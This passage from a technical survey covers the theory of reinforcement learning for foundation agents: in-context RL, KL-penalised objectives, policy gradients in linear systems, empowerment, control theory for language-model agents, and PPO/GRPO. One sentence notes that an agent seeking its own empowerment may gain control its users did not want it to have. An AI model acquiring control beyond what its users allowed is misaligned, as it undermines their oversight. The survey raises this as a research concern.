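To fix this, Ortega and colleagues let the model choose its own actions during training. At each step, the model samples an action, which enters the history. The expert, who knows the task, then reveals what it would have done in the same position. The model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action, even though nobody took that action. They call this counterfactual teaching. The model also learns to predict the environment's real response to its own action through an ordinary prediction loss, which they call factual teaching.

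In the two-box game, the model would open the wrong box in half the training rounds and find a frog. It would learn that its own choices give no evidence about where the prize is. If the model is flexible enough and training reaches the lowest possible loss, the trained policy equals the expert's policy with all past actions treated as interventions.

This resembles DAgger, which also relies on an expert's corrections. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner's predictions approach perfection, but self-delusion persists even with perfect predictions and unlimited data, so the corrections are still needed.

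An expert is rarely available to correct a model in this way, and Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning only from recordings. If the model picks a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of events, because the new recording may come from a different hidden task. A solution needs assumptions about what the expert might have known.

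### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by building the training data differently. They construct each example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) in four steps:

1. Draw a task from a pretraining distribution, such as a slot machine with random payout rates.
2. Collect a dataset D of states, actions and rewards from that task, for instance by acting at random.
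3. Draw a query state.
4. Label it with the optimal action for that task.

The transformer learns to predict the label from D and the query state. In a new task, D starts empty. The model samples an action from its prediction, adds the result to D, and repeats.

As in counterfactual teaching, the labels come from someone who knows the task, while the actions in the history come from someone who doesn't. Lee and colleagues state the second part as a formal condition, compliance, which requires each action in D to depend only on the current state and the data collected so far. A perfectly trained model then predicts

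$$M(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,\pi^{*}_{\tau}(a \mid s)$$

where τ ranges over the tasks and π*_τ is the optimal policy for task τ. Sampling from this prediction is Thompson sampling. In the five-arm example, after one failed pull of arm 3, the model would choose that arm 8% of the time and each of the others 23% of the time. Nobody trained it to explore. It explores because it is unsure which label is correct.

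For tasks with several steps, the theorem requires a small change to the training: the model must also see the states and actions so far in the current episode, so that it keeps acting on one guess about the task. Otherwise it could head for one possible goal at one step and another at the next. Lee and colleagues left out this change in their experiments and describe the simpler version as a convenient approximation.

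With the change, DPT inherits the guarantees of posterior sampling. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, its expected regret over K episodes is at most of order

$$C\,H^{3/2}\,S\,\sqrt{AK}$$

up to logarithmic factors. C is the largest ratio between a task's probability in use and its probability in pretraining. Regret grows with the square root of K, so four times as many episodes halve the average regret per episode. But the bound is loose. With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and C = 1, it drops below the largest possible regret only after about 500,000 episodes, ignoring constants.

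DPT learned far faster than this in experiments. Lee and colleagues tested it on 20 goals left out of pretraining, in a dark room of 10 × 10 squares with a reward at one unknown square. Over 40 episodes, it reached higher returns than RL², an earlier method trained with rewards, while an ordinary RL algorithm starting from scratch made no significant progress. When given a dataset of random moves with an average return of 1.1, DPT achieved a return of 61.5.

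The model can also outperform the algorithm that collected its data. In linear bandits, each action's expected reward is a weighted sum of d features. Lee and colleagues collected data with a version of Thompson sampling that ignores these features and has a regret bound that grows as √(AK), where A is the number of actions. The bound for DPT grows as d√K, which is ten times smaller when A = 10,000 and d = 10. DPT gets information from the optimal labels that behaviour cloning doesn't have.

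Most pretraining data violates the theorem's compliance condition. People who write text or operate robots act on things they know that the recording doesn't show, so their actions are evidence about the task. Lee and colleagues trained a second model on datasets biased towards expert actions. It did better than the first when both were given datasets with a similar bias, because an expert had chosen the actions and treating them as evidence was correct. A general agent may have a user's demonstration and its own attempts in the same history, so it has to treat identical actions differently depending on who took them. Ortega and colleagues conclude that such a model needs training on each token both as its own action and as someone else's.

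### Which learning algorithms can a transformer run?

Lee and colleagues assume that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, examine how large a transformer would have to be and how much data it would need. They proved that transformers can closely approximate three standard algorithms:

- **LinUCB**, for linear bandits, estimates each action's reward by regression, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest total.
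- **Thompson sampling**, also for linear bandits.
- **UCB-VI**, for MDPs whose states fit in a table, applies a similar bonus to value iteration on estimated transitions.

The proofs construct specific networks. For LinUCB, the network's layers perform successive steps of gradient descent on the regression problem, and the number of layers grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. For UCB-VI, 2H + 8 layers are enough, which is 28 for ten-step episodes, but the construction uses on the order of HS²A attention heads, or 500,000 for the small task above. Smaller networks may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

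The second half of their theory concerns learning. One algorithm collects the training histories and an expert algorithm labels them with actions. With n histories of T rounds and rewards between −1 and 1, the trained model's total reward differs from that of its target by at most a constant times

$$T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right)$$

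with probability at least 1 − δ. 𝒩 measures the size of the model class and ε_real how badly its best member fits the target. The target is the expert's average behaviour given only what the history reveals, which for optimal labels is Thompson sampling again.

𝓡 measures the mismatch between the two algorithms. To compute it, one divides the target's probability of each action by the collector's, multiplies these ratios over a whole history, and averages the product over the histories the target would produce. If the collector picks one of five arms uniformly at random each round and the target always pulls the same one, each round contributes a factor of 5. Over 20 rounds 𝓡 is then about 10^14, and the data needed grows in proportion to 𝓡. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that 𝓡 can grow exponentially with T.

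In algorithm distillation, the model learns to imitate the same algorithm that collected the data, so 𝓡 is 1. But if that algorithm is poor, the model will be too. Lin and colleagues suggest adding histories from the expert or a similar algorithm. If half the histories come from the target algorithm itself, 𝓡 can't exceed 2. They did this in their bandit experiment, taking half the data from Thompson sampling. This is easy with five arms, but developers who already had a good learning algorithm for every task would have less need for a pretrained one.

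Even with 𝓡 = 1, the bound is too weak to explain how close their transformer came to LinUCB. They trained it on 100,000 histories of 200 rounds, so T²/√n is about 126. If ln 𝒩 were 10,000, the bound would be about 12,600 points, ignoring constants, while the largest possible difference under the theorem's assumptions is 400.

### Getting labels without knowing the answer

A developer who simulates a slot machine knows its best arm, but for most real tasks nobody can supply the optimal action as a training label. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a separate RL agent on each of 80 dark-room tasks and used its actions as labels, which worked about as well as optimal ones. Lin and colleagues proved that labels estimated from complete histories are also enough, with an extra error term for how far the estimates depart from the correct beliefs. Both approaches still require solving each pretraining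 task first, at least approximately.

*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) does not use action labels. Its example is a news site that must recommend new articles every day. A model trained on earlier days predicts readers' responses from the articles' text. Before each recommendation, the model fills in every response not yet observed, including those of future readers. The algorithm then fits the best policy to the completed set of responses and follows it for one reader. This is also Thompson sampling, because the model generates a different plausible set of responses each time.

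If the model is perfect, the average regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{A\,\mathcal{H}}{2T}}$$

where 𝓗 is the entropy of the best policy's choices, a measure of how uncertain they are before any responses arrive. With five articles, one of which is best for everyone, and no idea which, 𝓗 is ln 5 and the bound over 1,000 readers is 0.063. If the text narrows the choice to two equally likely articles, it falls to 0.042. For imperfect models, the regret bound depends on the model only through its prediction loss on earlier tasks. That is a real advantage, since developers can measure this loss before deployment.

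The guarantee covers contextual bandits, where a recommendation does not affect which reader comes next. It would not apply to a robot, whose actions change the situations it meets later. It also assumes that the distribution of readers is known, and the basic version of the method trains on tables showing how every reader responded to every article.

### Does training find the right parameters?

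A transformer that can run a good algorithm may still learn a different one. Lin and colleagues assume that training finds the parameters with the highest likelihood, and Lee and colleagues assume an exact fit. Neither paper proves that training by gradient descent satisfies its assumption.

Recent theory has made some progress on reinforcement pretraining, in which the model learns from rewards or value estimates instead of expert labels. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) proved that one of the global minimisers of such a pretraining loss makes a transformer carry out temporal-difference learning in context. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to models that generate intermediate steps before answering.

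In this construction, each reasoning step the model generates is one temporal-difference update on the whole history. Suppose a process stays in a single state and earns 1 point per step, so its value at γ = 0.9 is 10. With a step size of 1, the model's successive estimates would be 1, 1.9 and 2.71, reaching 8.15 after 16 steps. Each step shrinks the error by a constant factor, as in value iteration. If the model has to estimate the process from a limited history, the error eventually stops falling, at a level that more reasoning steps can't reduce. That level is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the history.

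Xie and colleagues also proved that these parameters minimise their pretraining loss as the number of steps grows. Other minimisers may exist, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will reach. The theorem also covers only training data from a single process under one policy. Their experiment is more encouraging. They trained on 5,000 different processes with every parameter free to change, and the learned parameters came close to the predicted pattern.

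These results apply to a simplified transformer with linear attention that only estimates the value of a fixed policy. It never chooses an action, so the theorems do not cover exploration.

### Tasks outside the pretraining distribution

The constant C in the regret bound for DPT is infinite if a task that can occur in use had zero probability in pretraining. Suppose arm 5 was never the best arm in pretraining. A model that has learned the posterior exactly will never pull arm 5, whatever rewards the other arms give. If arm 5 is the best in use, the agent loses half a point every round, or 500 points in 1,000 rounds. A real network might generalise better than the exact posterior, but then the theorem would not apply to it.

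Training with rewards can fail in a related way. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a problem with two contexts and two actions, trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm. The policy has weights that respond to the context and a bias that favours one action in both contexts. If one action is right in 90% of the training tasks, the policy can earn 0.9 points on average by always choosing it, so training strengthens the bias. The paper proves that the policy learns to use the context if the tasks are sufficiently balanced, and that imbalance leads to poor performance outside the training distribution. The proof covers only this minimal case, although the advice to balance training tasks is easy to follow.

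Experimental results are mixed on how well in-context learners handle new tasks. Lee and colleagues found that DPT still worked in bandits with noise levels and reward types absent from its pretraining data. Lin and colleagues reported that their early models generalised poorly to shifted rewards and longer runs. Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, found that DPT's regret rose steeply as rewards became noisier, especially after pretraining on long histories biased towards expert actions. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since noise makes a bandit problem harder for any algorithm.

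Yang and Chen tried to reduce this increase in regret by adding a second network that predicts each arm's average reward. During pretraining, the policy gets a bonus for choosing arms that this network predicts badly. Regret then rose more slowly with noise, but the advantage faded at the highest noise levels. The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and its main version requires the true average rewards. Yang and Chen consider it a partial fix and regard modelling the uncertainty at each step, as Bayesian sampling does, as the principled solution.

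All of these tests changed the details of a familiar kind of problem. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges the criticism that such changes often leave the new tasks very similar to the old ones. Its agents were trained on six types of task in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds, and evaluated on four different types. They improved with experience on the new types, and the paper's method adapted faster than others based on algorithm distillation. This is better evidence than adapting to a change in noise, although all ten types belong to the same simulated environment.

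Scores like these also don't measure what happens while the agent is learning. Thompson sampling has to try actions that turn out to be wrong, and *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that researchers have overlooked the safety of in-context learning on unfamiliar tasks.

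## What do control theory and information theory contribute?

Liu and colleagues proposed building a theory of foundation agents from MDPs with more general states and actions, the control-as-inference framework, and information theory. Control theory also provides a rare proof that policy gradients reach the best policy in a problem with continuous states and actions.

### A larger definition of an MDP

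Liu and colleagues suggested extending the MDP so that states combine several kinds of input and actions include both physical movements and responses in language. A household robot's state could then contain a camera image and a spoken request, and its actions could include turning a joint and answering a question.

The standard definition already allows this because its states and actions can be any sets. Ding notes that some optimal policy uses only the current state if the transitions and rewards depend only on the current state and action and do not change over time. The larger definition therefore defines the problem precisely and determines what information the policy needs as input.

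With infinitely many actions, an optimal policy may not exist without a further condition. For example, if a robot can set a dial anywhere strictly between 0 and 1 and its reward is the number it chooses, a slightly higher setting is always available and always better. Finding a good action can also be hard. *Policy Gradient Methods* points out that maximising Q(s,a) over continuous actions often takes a lot of computation, even for an agent that already has nearly optimal action values.

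The definition also doesn't imply that learning one task helps with another. If no action leads from one task to another, the Bellman equation splits into a separate equation for each task, as it did for the two robot owners. Proving transfer requires an assumption about what the tasks have in common, which enlarging the sets of states and actions does not provide.

### Reward with a penalty for leaving a reference policy

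Control as inference treats the choice of actions as a problem in probability. It is closely related to an objective that developers often use to adapt a pretrained model. The agent starts from a reference policy, π_ref, and maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from that policy. For a single decision, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

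The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same objective and describes its two extremes. As β approaches zero, only the reward matters, and as β grows without limit, only the penalty does.

The best policy has an exact formula:

1. Define a candidate policy π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to one.
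2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z.
3. Substitute this for r(a) in the objective. The reference policy cancels, leaving J(π) = β log Z − β D_KL(π‖π*).
4. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only if π = π*. The candidate is therefore the unique best policy, with a score of β log Z.

Suppose a coding agent can respond to a failing test in three ways. It usually reruns the test, which earns no reward, sometimes makes a partial repair, and rarely finds the real fault.

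| Action | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test | 0.60 | 0 | 0.439 | 0.0003 |
| Make a partial repair | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.020 |
| Repair the real fault | 0.10 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.980 |

The average reward rises from 0.25 under the reference policy to 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy gave the real repair zero probability, the repair's probability would stay at zero for every positive β.

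The formula also limits how much the penalty can reduce the reward. If the reference probability of the real repair is 0.1, always making that repair scores 1 − β ln(1/0.1), which is 0.77 at β = 0.1. The best policy scores at least as much, and its reward is never below its score, so it loses at most 0.23. If the reference probability were one in a million, the limit would be 1.38, which is useless when no reward exceeds 1.

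This result applies to real agents as well as simplified ones, because π_ref can be the output distribution of any language model. It describes the solution to an optimisation problem but does not show that gradient training finds it. Repeating the step with each new policy as the reference is a form of mirror descent. In the table's example, ten exact steps at β = 1 give the same policy as one step at β = 0.1.

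### The soft Bellman equation

In a task with several steps, future value takes the place of immediate reward in the formula:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The best policy for the penalised objective is π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), where Q and V satisfy the Bellman optimality equation with a "soft" maximum instead of an ordinary one. The classical convergence proof still works because the soft maximum, like the ordinary one, never widens the largest gap between two sets of action values. Value iteration therefore converges at the same rate, but to this policy instead of the classical one.

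Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, found a class of problems in which this equation becomes much simpler. The controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and pays a KL penalty for departing from p(s′|s), the way the system behaves when left alone. The task ends at certain goal states, and there is no discounting. Todorov used costs, which correspond to rewards of zero or less. If we write z(s) = exp(V(s)/β), the equation becomes

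$$z(s) = e^{r(s)/\beta} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, z(s')$$

The equation no longer contains a maximum and is linear in z. Repeatedly computing the right-hand side converges exponentially fast, and in Todorov's simulations the number of iterations did not grow systematically with problem size. Z-learning, a version that learns from samples, converged faster than Q-learning in the larger of two grid worlds. Discounting makes the equation nonlinear.

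Few physical systems fit this description. A robot, for example, cannot choose the probability that a wet glass slips from its hand. Writing text fits much better because each token leads to exactly one longer text, so choosing the token's probability also chooses the next state's. If only the finished text receives a reward R, then z for an unfinished text is the average of exp(R/β) over the completions that the reference model would write. A developer could estimate this average by sampling completions, but would need many samples if good ones were rare.

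The match holds only until the agent calls a tool or waits for a user, because the agent does not control the reply. Solving the equation for every state would still require a table of all possible texts.

### Why conditioning on success is over-optimistic

The linear equation also appears in the problem of estimating a hidden state from a series of observations. *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (Todorov, 2008) showed that exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected cost from a state onwards, is proportional to the probability of the future observations in a matching estimation problem. Algorithms for one problem can therefore solve the other. This works only for a subclass of control problems, including those where the controller sets the transition probabilities itself.

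The same idea suggests a general way to derive a policy. The reference policy acts, and each run counts as a "success" with probability proportional to exp(total reward/β). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action, given that the run succeeded. For a single decision with a deterministic reward, this gives exactly the policy π* above.

When outcomes are random, conditioning on success changes the agent's beliefs about luck as well as its actions. Suppose an agent can take 0.6 points for certain or gamble on a coin toss that yields 1 point or 0. The reference policy picks each option half the time, and β = 0.1. Among successful runs, nearly all the gambles are ones that won. The conditioned policy therefore gambles 96% of the time and earns 0.504 points on average. The best policy for the penalised objective takes the certain points 73% of the time and earns 0.573 on average.

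Over several steps, the error is in how the two methods value the next state:

$$\text{Conditioning: } \beta \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')/\beta} \qquad\quad \text{Penalised objective: } \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The first expression is never smaller than the second, and it gives extra weight to good outcomes. For the gamble, it gives 0.93 points, whereas the true average is 0.5. Lowering β increases the overestimate, because the first expression approaches the value of the best possible outcome. Return-conditioned policies have a similar problem with luck.

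*What is value* traces the history of this field from early methods that condition on desired observations to later ones that use variational techniques. A variational method replaces an exact probability distribution with the closest one in a restricted family. To correct the optimism, we allow only distributions over runs in which the environment keeps its real transition probabilities, and look for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the distribution of successful runs. The transition probabilities are then the same in both distributions before conditioning, so they cancel. What remains to maximise is

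$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

This is the penalised objective summed over several steps. The correction removes the false belief about luck, but it requires the real transition probabilities or samples from the environment, so a corpus of successful runs alone is not enough.

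### Policy gradients in linear systems

Engineers often treat the task of keeping a machine near a target, such as holding a drone at a fixed height, as a linear-quadratic problem. The next state is a linear function of the present state x and the action u, x′ = Ax + Bu, and the cost is a quadratic function of both. The best policy is linear, u = −Kx, where K is a matrix called the gain. If A and B are known, a standard equation gives the best K. It is harder to determine whether a policy gradient method, which adjusts K step by step, will also find it.

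The cost is not a convex function of the gain K. For example, one controller might turn the state (x, y) into (10y, 0) at each step, and another might turn it into (0, 10x). Either controller brings any state to zero within two steps. Averaging their gains gives a controller that turns (x, y) into (5y, 5x), so the state grows fivefold at every step and the total cost is infinite. Convergence theorems for convex functions therefore do not apply.

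Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that gradient descent still reaches the best K. The proof relies on gradient dominance, which means that the cost C satisfies

$$C(K) - C(K^{*}) \;\le\; \mu\, \|\nabla C(K)\|^2$$

for some constant μ. If the gradient is zero, the left side must be zero too, so the policy is optimal. Sherman and colleagues assume a similar condition for their agnostic learners, whereas Fazel and colleagues prove theirs in three main steps:

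1. By Kakade and Langford's identity, the cost difference between K and K* is the sum of K's advantages over the states that K* visits.
2. Because the system is linear and the cost is quadratic, the advantage in each state is a quadratic function of the change in K. The most that such a change can save is proportional to the square of the function's slope at K.
3. If the starting states vary in every direction, the size of the cost's gradient limits that slope. Adding up the states gives the inequality.

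Take a one-dimensional system with x′ = 2x + u, a cost of x² + u² per step, and a start at x = 1. Left alone, the state doubles at every step. The policy u = −kx has a finite cost only if k is between 1 and 3:

$$C(k) = \frac{1 + k^2}{(k-1)(3-k)}$$

The minimum cost is 4.236, at k = 1.618, and the inequality holds with μ = 0.293. At k = 2, the cost is 5 and its slope is 4, so the inequality limits the excess over the minimum to 0.293 × 4² ≈ 4.7. The actual excess is 0.76.

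Gradient dominance also gives a convergence rate. For a function whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, the inequality in *Policy Gradient Methods* implies that a step of size 1/L lowers the cost by at least the squared gradient divided by 2L. Since the squared gradient is at least the excess cost divided by μ, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess. In the example, starting from k = 2 with a step size of 0.05, the excess cost falls from 0.76 to 0.18, then 0.04, then 0.009.

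The second step of the proof depends on linear dynamics. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* notes that the linear-quadratic regulator handles continuous states and actions but does not apply to non-linear systems. A robot's hand touching a glass and a website responding to a click are both non-linear.

The starting policy must also stabilise the system. At k = 0.5, the cost in the example is infinite, so there is no gradient to follow. Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021) removed this requirement in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*. Their method starts with a discount factor low enough that doing nothing has a finite cost, then gradually raises the discount factor. In the example, any value below 1/4 works, because x² quadruples at each step without control. Their guarantee also covers smooth non-linear systems,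 but only near an equilibrium.

Full observation matters because an agent that sees only part of the state needs a controller with memory. Tang, Zheng and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, showed that the gradient can be zero at such a controller even if it is not optimal. They also proved that a zero gradient guarantees optimality if none of the controller's memory is redundant. No comparable test exists for transformers, whose memory is much larger and whose dynamics are nonlinear.

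### Empowerment and what it guarantees

Liu and colleagues also suggested using information theory to measure an agent's ability to influence its environment and gather informative experience. One measure of influence is empowerment. It uses mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average. The empowerment of a state is the maximum mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the state that follows:

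$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates mutual information into two parts. One rewards an agent for having varied outcomes, and the other rewards it for being able to predict each outcome from its action. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot that can step to any of four neighbouring squares has 2 bits of empowerment. In a corner where two of those moves leave it in place, it can reach only three states, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits.

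Empowerment is attractive for pretraining because it needs no reward function, but maximising it can conflict with the task. The cleaning robot from earlier has one bit of one-step empowerment when its battery is Low, because it can choose between staying Low and becoming Charged. When Charged, it can only clean, and its battery level then changes at random, so its empowerment is zero. A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore let its battery run down and never recharge, which is the worse policy at γ = 0.9.

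*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves what high empowerment guarantees. It distinguishes between potential empowerment, which is the most control an agent could have from a given state, and effective empowerment, which is the control that a particular set of skills achieves. A skill is a policy the agent can choose to follow, such as "go left". The paper's definition of empowerment covers future states over a discounted period instead of the state after exactly n steps.

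Each policy produces a distribution over future states. Ji and colleagues proved that potential empowerment equals the radius of the set of distributions the agent can reach, measured by KL divergence from the best central distribution. In this sense, highly empowered states are central. In one of their grid worlds, the agent needs a key to reach part of the room. When following the policy that seeks potential empowerment, it first picks up the key, then goes to the middle of the room.

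They also linked empowerment to performance on new tasks. Suppose the environment has finitely many states and the reward of each state is an independent random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance equal to the number of states. Once the agent learns the rewards, it picks its best skill. Its average reward is then at least

$$\frac{I(Z; S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

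where I is the mutual information, in natural units, between the skill Z and the future state S₊. In a world with two states, an agent that can spend practically all its time in either has I = ln 2, so the bound is about 0.34. Its actual average is about 0.80.

This is a guarantee for a generalist in that it averages over unknown tasks. However, it makes the strong assumption that every state is equally likely to matter. Ji and colleagues proved that if the rewards favour some states, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and gain almost nothing from it. Even with evenly distributed rewards, the bound does not rank states correctly. In their example, a state that leads reliably to two outcomes has more empowerment than one that leads less reliably to three, but the second allows better adaptation.

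The guarantee also fails in continuous environments. A robot that can place a cup precisely at any of 1,000 points within a millimetre has about 10 bits of empowerment, yet every placement is equally useful to someone who wants a drink. Ji and colleagues proved a general version of this example, in which empowerment grows without limit while the benefit for any smoothly varying reward shrinks towards zero. They conclude that the old hypothesis, that empowerment helps with a wide range of goals, is only partly true.

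Influence also differs from knowledge, as *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves with two small examples. In the first, an agent sees a hidden variable but its actions do nothing, so it has perfect knowledge of the variable and zero empowerment. In the second, an agent never sees the hidden variable but can set an unrelated m-bit switch, so it has m bits of empowerment and no knowledge of the variable. Maximising empowerment therefore does not ensure that an agent gathers informative experience, the other half of what Liu and colleagues suggested.

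Computing empowerment is easier than solving a Bellman equation in one respect, because each state poses a separate concave optimisation problem that needs no values from neighbouring states (*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, 2026). But with ten actions and ten steps, there are already ten billion action sequences to consider. To move towards empowered states, an agent must also solve an ordinary RL problem with empowerment as its reward, which brings back all the earlier difficulties with Bellman updates. According to Ji and colleagues, no previous method maximises potential empowerment in large continuous environments, and the skill-learning methods that do scale maximise effective empowerment instead.

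An agent that seeks its own empowerment may gain control its users did not want it to have. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead trains an assistant to increase the influence of the *human's* actions on future states.

### Control theorems for language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have begun to apply control theory to agents built on language models. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) studies an AI system that adjusts a controller's settings, switches between controllers, calls tools and changes its goals while a machine is running.

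Switching between controllers can be dangerous even if each one is safe by itself. The two controllers described above each bring the state to zero in two steps. Starting from (1, 0), if an agent alternates between them at every step, the state becomes (0, 10), then (100, 0), then (0, 1,000). If the agent keeps each controller for two steps before switching, the state reaches zero.

Eslami and Yu prove a general version of this rule using Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from its target. Suppose this measure falls at a rate κ under every controller, changes to the settings reduce that rate by at most a, and each switch multiplies the measure by at most ν. The system converges exponentially to its target if κ is larger than a and the average time between switches satisfies

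$$\tau > \frac{\ln \nu}{\kappa - a}$$

With κ = 0.5 per second, a = 0.1 and ν = 2, the agent must wait at least 1.73 seconds on average between switches. In a second theorem, delays and changing goals reduce the same margin. If slow reasoning and tool calls reduce it by another 0.2, the minimum average wait doubles to 3.47 seconds, so a slower agent must switch less often.

In a simulation with two state variables and no delay, the formula gave a minimum of 1.30 seconds, and the system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. The agreement is good, but the simulation did not include a language model. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the required constants may be hard to establish for a language model, and they leave out errors in interpreting language. The theorem also assumes that every controller the agent can select is stable, which is much of what a developer would want to prove.

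Another approach treats the model's mistakes as outside disturbances, like gusts of wind. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, does this to apply input-to-state stability, the property that bounded disturbances have bounded effects. For example, if the next state is x′ = 0.5x + e and the error e is never larger than 1, then x eventually stays within about 2 of zero. If the error can reach 100, the limit becomes 200. The theorem turns a bound on the model's errors into a bound on the system's behaviour, but the error bound has to be established separately. A stable system can also be unsafe, since a drone can hit a wall and still return to its target height. Barrier functions address safety by keeping a system inside a chosen set of states.

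Stronger guarantees are available when the agent has fewer choices. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) compares six recent control-theoretic approaches to language-model agents. One has a formal Lyapunov certificate for a deterministic policy that selects tools from a finite list. Three others, including the paper's own method for choosing what goes into the model's input, rely on experiments. According to the paper, its method cannot have an equally strong guarantee because the system it controls is a language model with fixed weights and random outputs.

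## Can reinforcement learning from a base model be proved to reach an optimal policy?

Yes, this can be proved for a simplified model of language-model training that includes a step many developers leave out. Whether gradient training reaches the best policy, and how efficiently, depends on how often the base model already writes good responses and whether training preserves that ability.

The theorems treat each task as a contextual bandit. The model receives a prompt x, writes a complete response y, and gets a reward r(x,y). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many implementations also treat the whole response as one action and do not discount rewards. Because the task ends after the response, the learner needs no Bellman updates, but it must still find good responses among an enormous number of possible texts.

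### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

REINFORCE samples responses from the current model and moves the parameters θ in the direction

$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where b is a baseline such as the average reward. A response that beats the baseline becomes more likely. Subtracting b reduces the noise without changing the average update.

Sampling long responses is slow, so proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reuses each batch, commonly for one to four gradient steps. It computes the ratio ρ between a response's probability under the new policy and under the policy that wrote it, then maximises the average of

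$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,A\big)$$

Here A is the advantage, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose c = 0.2 and a response had a probability of 0.10. The response stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. Updates for other responses can still move its probability further, because all responses share the same parameters.

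Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, doesn't use the extra network that PPO uses to estimate advantages. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If only one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards.

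PPO's clipped objective lacks the improvement guarantee that motivated TRPO. Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher-Rao Geometry*, point out that it is not a lower bound on the policy's improvement, so raising it can still make the policy worse. They replace clipping with a smooth penalty derived from the Fisher–Rao distance between probability distributions. Their variant never makes the policy worse, and its distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n updates if the algorithm can set each action's probability directly. For linearly parameterised policies, an approximation error remains.

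PPO's problem mostly disappears when each episode is one prompt and one response, because the new policy does not affect which prompts arrive. The average of ρA is then exactly the gain in reward, and the clipped average is never larger than that gain. With exact advantages, any update that raises the clipped objective above zero therefore improves the policy. However, the policy can still take far too long to reach the optimum, even if every update improves it.

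### Response coverage and best-of-N

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure the quality of a starting policy by its response coverage:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^{*}_x \mid x)}\right]$$

𝒴*ₓ is the set of responses with the highest possible reward for prompt x. The fraction is the average number of attempts the model needs to produce one of them, so a lower value is better. Coverage averages this number over prompts, and hard prompts dominate the result. If a model succeeds half the time on one prompt and once in a hundred attempts on another, and the two are equally likely, its coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. Coverage is infinite if the model has no chance of success on even one prompt that can occur.

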